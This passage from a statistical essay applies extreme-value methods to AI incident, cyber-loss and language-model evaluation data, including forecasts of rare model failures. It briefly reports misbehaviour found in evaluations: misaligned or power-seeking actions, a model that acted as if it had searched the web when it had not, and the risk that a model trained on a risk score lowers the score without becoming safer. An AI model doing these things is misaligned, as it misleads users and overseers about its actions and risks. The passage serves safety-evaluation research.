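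Pooling is a sensible compromise if the sectors are broadly alike. If one of them is exceptional and has few recorded incidents, pooling will hide the sector that matters most. The analyst also has to estimate v, and that estimate would be poor with only seven risk domains in the tracker's export.

Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, derive the weights that make a pooled estimate as precise as possible when the samples differ in size and depend on each other. These weights do not make the samples comparable, which is a problem for banks that add other banks' losses to their own records. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, note that it is unclear whether a loss at one bank could occur at another, and on what scale. They cite evidence that the losses of individual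 banks have a finite mean while pooled losses may not. An AI developer that added other companies' incidents to its own could have the same problem.

### Does the prior supply the answer?

A prior can also come from outside the data, as it routinely does in insurance. Albrecher and Beirlant describe insurers combining a few extreme claims with information about related risks and expert opinion, and sometimes pricing a risk with no data at all. The objection is that the prior will determine the result when there are so few exceedances.

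The standard-error formula implies that a normal prior for ξ with standard deviation d carries about as much information as ((1 + ξ)/d)² exceedances. At ξ = 0.6, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 is equivalent to about 64 exceedances, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 is equivalent to about 256.

Suppose two analysts both use a prior for the shape with a standard deviation of 0.2, but one centres it at 0.3 and the other at 0.9. If both see the same ten exceedances, which alone give an estimate of 0.6, their combined estimates are 0.34 and 0.86. With σ at $0.4 million, the second analyst's chance of an excess above $100 million is about 900 times the first's. With 200 exceedances, the ratio would be about five. The objection is therefore largely right for the number of extreme AI incidents now on record.

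Enough data can outweigh a prior. Pacifici and colleagues used a prior that gives a one-in-three probability that ξ is above 1, but after 118 exceedances their 95% interval for ξ had an upper limit of 0.68.

Some standard priors leave the data no chance to do this. *INLA goes extreme* (2018) uses a penalised complexity prior, which makes a value of ξ less probable the further its curve is from an exponential one. For positive ξ, the distance is:

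distance = ξ × √(2/(1 − ξ))

The prior probability of a distance greater than D is e^(−rD), where the analyst chooses the rate r. The probability that ξ exceeds 0.6 is 26% if r is 1 and about 0.1% if r is 5. The distance becomes infinite as ξ approaches 1, and *Reparameterization of extreme value framework for improved Bayesian workflow* (2022) confirms that the prior exists only below 1. The prior therefore rules out an infinite mean before anyone sees the data.

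That restriction makes sense for rainfall, where ξ is usually small, but it would be a poor default for AI incidents, since the estimates of ξ for cyber losses mentioned earlier are 1.4 to 1.7. Even below 1, the prior depends on how distance is defined. *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023) uses a different distance and gets a prior that penalises heavy tails less at the same setting.

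A model without an explicit prior still makes assumptions about the shape ξ. In *Extremal Random Forests*, a fixed shape is the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, so using one ξ for all groups is equivalent to a prior, worth infinitely many exceedances, that their shapes do not differ. Assuming an exponential tail fixes ξ = 0 just as firmly. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 is a weaker assumption than either, and it is easier to criticise because the analyst has to state it.

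This reply shows that everyone makes assumptions, not that any particular prior is right. *Combined Tail Estimation Using Censored Data and Expert Information* (2019), which adds experts' guesses to insurance data, acknowledges that the weight a guess deserves can't be determined from a single guess. An analyst of AI incidents could report how many observed exceedances would carry as much weight as the prior, and repeat the calculation with a prior that a reasonable critic would choose. If the two tail probabilities differ 900-fold, the data are not enough to determine the tail probability.

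### Robust estimates and the largest incident

A single record can dominate a small sample. If a typical sample of 50 from group B gives ξ = 0.6, adding one excess of $100 million raises the estimate to about 0.9. The estimated chance of another excess that large rises from 1 in 4,300 to about 1 in 430. If the $100 million figure came from a lawyer's opening demand or a misplaced decimal point, the estimate would be wrong.

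Robust methods limit the influence of any one record. Ruckdeschel and Horbenko (2010), in *Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models*, assume that most losses follow a GPD, while a small share could come from any distribution. They start with a rough estimate based on medians, which a few outliers can't move far. They then add a correction that caps the effect of each loss, choosing the cap to minimise the worst-case error for a given share of bad records. This protection makes the standard error somewhat larger when all the records are good.

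The method assumes that the contaminating losses are not part of the risk being estimated. As Horbenko and colleagues concede, nobody can tell without error whether a huge loss is a one-off or could happen again. Robust estimates are therefore more useful as a check on the records than as a replacement for maximum likelihood. When the robust and maximum likelihood estimates disagree, the analyst should verify each of the largest losses, correct or drop any that are wrong, and give the rest full weight.

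## Testing tail predictions on cyber losses

Cyber incidents are probably the closest comparison for AI incidents, because researchers have fitted GPDs with covariates to thousands of cyber losses and then tested the models on later years. In both fields the harm involves software, one flaw or supplier can hurt many organisations at once, and the technology changes so fast that old records may be a poor guide to future losses. The categories also overlap, since an AI agent that leaks customer data causes a cyber incident.

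Cyber records are better than AI incident records in some ways. Thousands include a dollar loss, and US rules require public disclosure of health-data breaches affecting 500 or more people. But the covariates in cyber records mostly describe the victim's characteristics, such as revenue and workforce, and none corresponds to an AI system's degree of autonomy. AI incidents also include deaths and other harms that never appear in a company's accounts. Cyber losses can therefore show how well the method works with better data, but not the value of ξ for AI.

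### The Advisen losses

Malavasi and colleagues used records of 132,126 cyber incidents at 49,495 organisations between 2008 and 2020. The records came from Advisen, a US company that gathers reports from news media, regulators and other public sources. Only 3,792 of the incidents (2.9%) had both a stated loss and data on the company's revenue and number of employees. Companies often hide cyber incidents to protect their reputations, so the usable losses may not be typical.

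Advisen sorts events into 14 risk types, such as phishing, malicious data breaches and cyber extortion. The other covariates were the year, the sector (finance, healthcare or other), whether the company was in the US, its revenue and workforce (three classes each), and whether the event was linked to other losses in the same company or elsewhere.

The losses are extremely uneven. In the largest category, unauthorised contact or disclosure, the median loss was about $30,000 and the mean was $3.56 million. The Hill estimator typically gave a tail index below 0.5, equivalent to ξ above 2. Malavasi and colleagues conclude that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

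The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. For each risk type, the threshold was the lowest at which a test did not reject a GPD. For eight of the 14 types that threshold was zero, so the "tail" included every recorded loss. One of these types had only 39 losses, and a test on a sample that small will rarely reject any distribution.

A lognormal distribution, whose mean is always finite, also fitted the full set of losses better than a GPD, with an AIC of 15,657 against 16,188. That comparison mostly reflects ordinary losses, so it doesn't rule out an infinite mean either. In the regression, some combinations of covariates gave a tail index above 1, which implies an infinite mean. For one hypothetical company, losses from malicious data breaches had a finite mean if the breaches were isolated and an infinite mean if they were linked to other losses.

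### Effects on scale and shape

The study fits a joint model of all risk types and a separate model for each type. The joint model uses the largest 41% of losses. The effects below are some of its estimates, converted to σ and ξ. All four shape effects are significant at the 5% level.

| Covariate | Compared with | σ multiplied by | ξ multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Sectors other than finance and healthcare | 0.72 | 0.47 |
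| Finance | Sectors other than finance and healthcare | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| US company | Company elsewhere | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| Top third by revenue | Bottom third by revenue | 1.36 | 1.30 |

If these estimates are right, a ξ of 1.5 in the comparison sectors would correspond to about 0.7 in healthcare, where the mean loss would be finite. Finance has a larger estimated scale and a lighter tail, so a model of typical losses would overstate its share of the largest ones. Risk type had less influence. Of its 13 shape coefficients, only the one for network and website disruption was significant at the 5% level, and it indicated a heavier tail.

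The separate models produced many more significant coefficients, but some were fitted to very little data. The model for IT processing errors estimated 16 coefficients from 39 losses, and the one for configuration errors estimated 20 from 57. As the previous section showed, detecting a difference of 0.4 in ξ between two groups takes about 196 exceedances in each. Highly significant results from such small samples probably reflect overfitting.

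The signs of the coefficients are also easy to misread, because the regression models the tail index, 1/ξ, and a higher index means a lighter tail. The paper's discussion describes cyber extortion as becoming more severe over time, but the positive coefficient on time in the tail-index equation means its tail is getting lighter. The discussion also describes accidental data disclosures as less severe in the US, but the negative coefficient means their tail is heavier there.

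Malavasi and colleagues then tested whether the separate models fitted better than the joint one. They used Vuong's test, which is based on how much the ratio of the two models' likelihoods varies from loss to loss. The test could not distinguish the models, and they concluded that the risk types do not differ in their tails. That doesn't follow, because both versions let σ and ξ depend on risk type. The separate version only also lets the effects of sector, company size and the other covariates differ by type. Failing to detect a difference is also weak evidence that none exists when a few huge losses make the comparison noisy.

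The joint and separate models did differ when losses were replaced with their ranks. In the joint rank regression, none of the individual risk types was significant, while the year, a large workforce and US location almost always were. Ranks are useful for checking whether a few extreme losses drive a result, but they can't confirm an effect on ξ, because the largest loss has the same rank whether it is $100 million or $10 billion.

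### Scoring a predicted distribution

A better check on a covariate is to fit the model to earlier years, predict the distribution of each later loss and compare the predictions with the actual losses. This requires a score, a number calculated from the predicted distribution and the actual loss. For the scores in this subsection, lower is better. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) calls a score proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. Under an improper score, forecasters can get a lower expected score by reporting a distribution they know is wrong.

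A common proper score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the predicted probability of a loss of at most z, and y is the actual loss, then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the loss was at most z and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives a 99% chance that a loss will be at most $100 million. The squared gap between that probability and the term is 0.0001 if the loss is smaller and 0.98 if it is larger. The CRPS adds up these squared gaps over all values of z.

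Most losses are ordinary, so a model can get a good average CRPS while predicting the tail badly. A tail-weighted score multiplies the squared gap at each level z by a weight w(z). If w is 1 above a chosen level and 0 below it, only predictions about higher levels affect the score.

Scoring only the incidents that turned out to be catastrophic makes it the best strategy to predict a catastrophe every time, because false alarms are not penalized. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes this problem and recommends proper weighted scores instead, which include every incident.

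An infinite mean causes a different problem, because the CRPS and its weighted versions are proper only for distributions with finite means, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) state in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. For very large losses, the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the loss. If losses have an infinite mean, the average score does not converge and a single incident can determine which model scores best, even when the score puts more weight on the tail.

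One remedy is to apply the CRPS to the logarithm of each loss, which has a finite mean even when the loss does not. This is equivalent to using the weight 1/z. The results of Allen and colleagues imply that the score remains proper because the transformation is the same for every forecast. Another option is the logarithmic score, which is minus the log of the predicted density at the actual loss. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) notes that people often use it successfully to tell tail structures apart.

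Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, for any proper score, a forecast with a heavier tail than the true distribution can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. Mixing a little of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one produces such a forecast. Suppose the true distribution is that of invented group A from earlier (ξ = 0.2), and the forecast is 99% A and 1% group B (ξ = 0.6). The forecast overstates the chance of an excess above $100 million 29-fold, but its expected logarithmic score is worse than the true distribution's by at most 0.01 per incident.

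This objection is serious when scores are used to choose ξ, but less so when they are used to choose between forecasts of a stated loss level. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that expected scores are still valuable unless the tail index is all that matters, and Brehmer and Strokorb agree that high percentiles are easier to score.

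*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes two direct checks on the tail. The first compares how often losses exceed a high level with how often the model predicted they would. The second checks whether the sizes of the excesses match the predicted distributions. A model can pass the first check and fail the second if it predicts the right number of large losses but assigns high risk to the wrong incidents.

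### A score based on residuals

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, deal with the infinite mean in another way. They convert each loss to its quantile residual r, the same quantity used earlier to check a model's fit, and score that instead:

residual score = E|Z − r| − ½E|Z − Z′|

Here Z and Z′ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula is the CRPS of a standard normal forecast when the outcome is r. It is finite unless the model's cumulative probability at the loss is exactly 0 or 1. A second version, the residual energy score, raises the distances to a power β.

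The residual score is not proper, because the transformation depends on the forecast being judged. If the forecasts are correct, the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and the average score is 0.56. Forecasts that are too wide produce residuals too close to 0. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average score is 0.33. Forecasts that are too narrow produce residuals that are too spread out. If the standard deviation is 2, the average score is 1.22.

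According to the paper, higher scores are better, which means that the score rewards forecasts that are too narrow. If lower scores are better instead, it rewards forecasts that are too wide. Neither rule favours the correct forecast, and weighting the right tail doesn't fix this. The scores can show that two sets of forecasts differ, but they are unreliable evidence about which set is better.

### Predicting the next year's losses

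The follow-up covers 2008 to 2021 and includes about 4,300 events with a recorded loss. Malavasi and colleagues fitted each model to five years of data, predicted the next year's losses, and moved the window forward by one year. This gave nine test years, 2013 to 2021, with 1,380 losses. In each window the threshold was close to the median loss, so the test covers roughly the larger half of losses rather than only catastrophic ones.

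The basic model included the year, sector, company size, location and links to other events. The paper added one of seven cyber risk classifications at a time and compared the result with a model that had no classification and with one that assigned events to four categories at random. The table gives the test statistics for scores weighted towards the right tail. Values above 1.64 count as a significant advantage at the 5% level, assuming that higher is better, as the paper claims.

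| Classification | CRPS version, against none | CRPS version, against random | Energy version, against none | Energy version, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen (14 types of event) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| Romanosky (four types of event) | 2.28 | 4.93 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Eling (causes of operational risk) | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| Tail (Advisen types grouped by GPD residuals) | 1.54 | 1.74 | 1.53 | 2.18 |
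| Body (Advisen types grouped by lognormal residuals) | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| Frequency & Severity | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Type & Importance | 1.81 | 1.15 | 1.74 | 1.98 |

Four of the seven classifications never did significantly better than no classification or a random one. The other three, Romanosky, Tail and Type & Importance, did so in some comparisons, but none did so in all four. Type & Importance also did significantly better than no classification under the three other CRPS weightings, with test statistics from 1.91 to 2.07. It combines the kind of event with the typical loss in the victim's sector, so its advantage may come from extra information about sectors rather than types of attack.

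Many of the statistics fall suspiciously close together, between 1.44 and 1.55. Each is the sum of the score differences divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If two incidents have equal differences that far outweigh all the others, the result is about √2, or 1.41, regardless of the sample size. The clustering therefore suggests that a few incidents may dominate many of the comparisons.

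The test results also depend on the reference distribution. When Malavasi and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with a lognormal one in the CRPS version, Romanosky's statistic against no classification fell from 2.28 to 1.50, while Advisen's rose from 1.47 to 1.71. They attribute the additional significant results to the lognormal's sensitivity to heavy-tailed data.

They also tested whether their method had enough statistical power. They simulated 148,000 losses from the fitted Type & Importance model, drew 10,000 samples of each size, and counted how often the test selected that model over one with no classification. Because the losses were simulated from that model, a good test should select it more often as the sample grows.

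| Sample size | CRPS version, equal weights | CRPS version, right tail | Energy version, right tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 41% | 3% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| 500 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The equally weighted test has zero power even at the largest sample size in the table, meaning that it never favours the true model. If the test only lacked data, it would still favour the true model in about 5% of samples by chance. The zeros therefore suggest that the score is biased towards the wrong model, as an improper score can be, and more data would not correct that bias. Malavasi and colleagues attribute the zeros to a lack of data and estimate that the test would need another 40 to 50 years of records, but the table doesn't support that estimate.

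The right-tail results also cast doubt on the explanation that the real test lacked power. If the simulation is realistic, 1,380 losses should have been more than enough to detect an advantage as large as the simulated one. The advantage in the real data may therefore be smaller than the fitted model implies.

An appendix reports a test that doesn't depend on the residual score. It applies an Anderson–Darling test to each test year to check whether the residuals look normal, as they should if the predictions are right. The predictions failed at the 1% level in eight of the nine years without a classification, and in five with Type & Importance. This is some evidence for that classification, although small samples make the test easier to pass, particularly in 2020 and 2021. Passing also doesn't prove that a forecast is good. Allen, Koh and colleagues give an example in which forecasts that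 are too high half the time and too low the other half produce perfectly normal residuals.

### Fitted effects and future losses

Another appendix reports the models' scores on the data used to fit them. With the right-tail version of CRPS, the statistic for Advisen against no classification was 2.08 in the fitted data, a significant advantage, but only 1.47 in later years. The statistic for Romanosky rose from 0.28 to 2.28, and the one for Type & Importance rose from −1.91 to 1.81. These figures show that the ranking in the fitted data didn't predict the ranking in later years, but they don't establish which classification is best, because the residual score is unreliable.

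A significant shape coefficient in the fitted data is therefore not evidence that the covariate predicts future extremes. It may describe a few past disasters, or a relationship that has since changed. Significance tests also assume the analyst chose the model before seeing the data, which is rarely true with many possible covariates and two equations to put them in. The effects of healthcare and revenue on ξ in the earlier study could be real, but neither paper tests them separately on later losses.

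Malavasi and colleagues also removed the largest losses from the test data to check whether they were obscuring a real benefit from the classifications. Removing them did not help the classifications and often reduced their advantage. This is a useful check on the researchers' explanation, but it has the same weakness as the main test because it uses the same score.

### Do risk types predict frequency?

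The follow-up reaches a more positive conclusion about frequency, and recommends that insurers use risk types to predict the number of cyber incidents but not their severity. The text says that chi-squared tests rejected equal performance in every case. The paper's own table shows otherwise. Against no classification, the p-values were below 0.05 in only four of nine years:

| Test year | p-value against no classification |
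|---|---|
| 2013, 2014, 2016, 2017 | below 0.001 for every classification |
| 2015 | 0.109 for every classification |
| 2018 | 0.084 for every classification |
| 2019 | 0.084 or 0.120, depending on the classification |
| 2020, 2021 | 0.199 for every classification |

Compared with a random classification, the results were significant in the same four years, and two of the seven classifications were also significant in 2019. The paper reports similar conclusions from a test of the whole period but gives no figures.

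The p-values are also nearly identical for classifications with four categories and with 14. If the categories explained the results, the p-values should differ more. The tests may instead be detecting something about the year that is common to all the models. A chi-squared test can also show that two distributions of counts differ without showing that one predicts better. These tests are therefore weak evidence that risk types help to predict frequency, although they may well help, since extortion and phishing became more common in the earlier study while several other types became rarer.

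### A similar test for AI incidents

An analyst with dollar losses for AI incidents could avoid most of these problems by scoring the logarithm of the loss and choosing the covariates before looking at the test data. The analyst should also split the data into training and test samples by date. If fifty losses from one shared defect were divided at random between the two samples, the model would be tested on losses with the same cause as some of those it was fitted to.

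The analyst should also choose a high loss level in advance and compare the predicted and actual numbers of incidents above it. This works even if the mean is infinite, but it can take years to distinguish two models. Suppose there are 150 test incidents a year, about as many as in the cyber study. If one model gives an average chance of 1% of exceeding the level and another gives 2%, they predict 1.5 and 3 such incidents a year. Seeing three in a year would be only 1.8 times as likely under the second model as under the first. Over nine years the predicted totals would be 13.5 and 27, and the actual count would usually show which model was closer, but by then many of the AI systems in the earliest records would be obsolete.

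## Estimating rare failures from evaluation data

Evaluations of AI systems seem to avoid the main problems with incident records. An evaluator can run the same test thousands of times, so failures need not be scarce. The evaluator also knows exactly how many runs the failures came from, and sets the covariates, for example by giving a model the same tasks with and without internet access. But evaluations measure how a system behaves, so an analyst estimating catastrophic harm still has to work out how much damage that behaviour would do.

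### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound on p:

p ≈ 3/n

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. Even after a million, it could be 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day.

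Estimating a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability μ occurs on average once in 1/μ ordinary runs. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is about one over the square root of the number of failures observed. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate with a 10% error therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs.

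The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 100 prompts 10,000 times each gives a million outputs but only 100 prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always causes a failure, there is a 90% chance that the 100 prompts include none of these. The evaluator would see no failures in a million outputs and might report a bound of 3 in a million, when the true rate is at least 1 in 1,000.

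### Extrapolating from near-failures

Even a query that has never caused a failure has some probability of causing one. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that the evaluation was too small to show. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query. The evaluator can sample many outputs and count the failures. If the behaviour is one specific text, the model's own word probabilities give p directly.
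2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). While p lies between 0 and 1, ψ can take any value.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher, and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b by least squares.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. This gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a. Converting it back gives the forecast for the riskiest query, exp(−e^(−ψ_n)).

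In an invented example with a line through two points instead of ten, one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100,000, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 1,000. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by 0.6.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
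| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 million | 22% |

No query in an evaluation of 1,000 looks dangerous, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that fails about one time in twelve.

A straight line for log S means that high scores have an exponential tail, which is a GPD with ξ = 0 and σ = −1/a. Jones and colleagues support this choice with an analogy to the scaling laws of model training and with the quality of their forecasts. If the curve still passed through the first two rows of the table, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 8.3% to 43% with ξ = 0.2 and fall to 1.7% with ξ = −0.2.

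The fitted tail also yields the share of queries above any chosen elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. With 100,000 queries that each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, it is about 63%.

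### How accurate the forecasts are

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 harmful requests. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries. Other tests used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Across all the tests, deployment was up to three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation.

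They compared their method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: riskiest query | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.80 | 3.66 |
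| Misuse: at least one failure | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned actions: riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that cause one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The straight-line tail does better in every row, which supports modelling the extremes separately from ordinary scores. Its errors are still large. An average error of 1.67 means being off by a factor of about 47, compared with 235 for the log-normal forecast. The riskiest-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

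Increasing the evaluation size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the straight-line forecast's average error for the riskiest query from 2.02 to 1.34, while the log-normal forecast's error barely changed. The straight-line forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal, which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

Most of the misuse tests used the probability of one exact sentence as a stand-in for harmful help in general. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs per query and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. The average error for the riskiest query was just 0.17, but they tested only requests for which no query in a sample of 100 had an elicitation probability above 0.5.

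The method has performed less well on real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The score was based on the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models tested.

Jones and colleagues trace such errors to three sources. The ten or so highest scores are noisy, the true tail may curve away from the line, and deployment may include a rare kind of input that is missing from the evaluation. The third is the pooled-groups problem described earlier, in which a small group with a heavier tail supplies nearly all the extremes. In one of their constructed tests, specially optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the total. At that rate, an evaluation set of 44 prompts has a 13% chance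 of containing at least one, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance. The researchers generated all the queries for a given request with the same instructions, so their evaluation sets probably missed fewer kinds of input than a sample of real prompts would.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until the line fits. This reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer, so they also checked the trained models with measurements not used in training.

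### Making failures more frequent during tests

Instead of extrapolating, an evaluator can make failures more common and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, an altered model that fails often produces the outputs, and each failure receives a weight:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h_i × P(output i, original model) / P(output i, altered model)

Here k is the number of outputs, and h_i is 1 if a grader judges output i to be a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the altered model's outputs are failures, and each failure is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

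In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built such altered models by changing the internal activations linked to refusing requests. They tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful queries and compared the estimates with plain counts from 10,000 outputs per query. Importance sampling gave similar answers with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. With plain counting, a sample of 500 outputs would have only a 5% chance of containing such a failure.

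This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. Counting failures in 10,000 outputs gives little information about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left queries with no counted failures out of the comparison.

They then tested whether estimates for some queries predict the risk from others. They took 309 of the queries, generated 25 rewordings of each, and randomly split the resulting 7,725 queries into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

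1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions closely tracked the results in the deployment set, but the test was fairly easy because rewordings of the same query could be in both sets. With 25 rewordings per query, each with a 30% chance of being in the evaluation set, almost every query would have at least one there. The test therefore shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings, but it is much weaker evidence that the method works for new topics. The test also used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so for any τ above the highest evaluation estimate, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero.

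Several other methods published in 2026 also reduce the number of runs:

- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs are likely to cause errors and samples more of them. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. Plain counting would need about 100 million runs for that precision at 0.01%. Models that were all more than 99.9% accurate differed by up to 2.4-fold in their estimated failure rates.
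- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically shift effort towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in failure.
- Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion in very small models. Some existing methods often return an estimate of exactly zero at these levels. The best method depended on the relative cost of errors: one that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty.

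*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to these methods because deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous, even in a test.

### Estimating the tail of a graded score

Most of these methods estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate exceedance probabilities for a score with many levels, which is closer to a severity distribution. They scored responses for length and repetition, both of which waste computing resources.

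One method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, and generates variations that score at least as high as the lowest score among those kept. Each repetition raises the minimum score, and multiplying the probabilities of passing each step gives the tail probability. For the model Qwen3-14B, three steps of 10% and a final one of 41% gave a probability of 0.1³ × 0.41, or about 4 in 10,000, for almost complete repetition, using 3,700 responses. In four cases with more common failures, the average estimates agreed with plain counting.

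The length results show why a GPD may not suit such a score. For one set of prompts, about 10% of Qwen3-14B's responses were longer than 440 tokens (words or parts of words), 1% were longer than 645, and 0.33% reached 20,000. A GPD fitted above 440 tokens would need a ξ of about 4 to match these figures. More plausibly, most responses end normally, while a few get stuck in a loop and continue until the evaluator's limit stops them. The lengths would then come from a mixture of two processes, and because of the limit, we can't observe how long the stuck responses would have been.

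### Simulating a deployment

An accurate estimate from artificial prompts may not apply to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues address this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that a grader marks as misbehaviour is the forecast of the new model's misbehaviour rate in deployment. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it now uses the method in its safety reviews before release.

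The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models. Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour type and deployment, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. When a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the misbehaviour types where the simulation could be compared with tests built from difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

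The simulation had less of an advantage over assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. The largest error involved a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which better engineering could reduce.

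These rates are far higher than those that matter most for catastrophic risk. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance that it would is about 10%). They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, which would apply importance sampling to realistic prompts.

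### Adding covariates to the tail

Distributional regression could connect these separate estimates. Let the outcome be the elicitation score ψ of each query, and let the covariates x be the model version, the type of task and whether the model has tools. Above a threshold u, the model would be:

P(ψ > u + y | x) = π(x) × (1 + ξ(x)y/σ(x))^(−1/ξ(x))

Here π(x) is the share of queries above the threshold, which a logistic regression can estimate. Jones and colleagues' method is the special case with ξ = 0 and a separate line for each model and behaviour. A regression could test that assumption and show whether tool access makes high scores more common, stretches the tail or makes it heavier. The equation for ξ should not use a log link, because that would rule out ξ = 0.

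Evaluations could supply enough data for this. By the earlier formula, the standard error of ξ near zero is 0.32 with ten scores, but 0.045 with the 500 scores in the top 5% of 10,000 queries. Distinguishing a ξ of 0 from a ξ of 0.2 takes about 480 exceedances per group, or 9,600 queries per group at the same percentile threshold. Jones and colleagues generated ten times that many queries for each request. An evaluator could also run every query both with and without tools, so that the effect of tool access isn't confused with the effect of task type.

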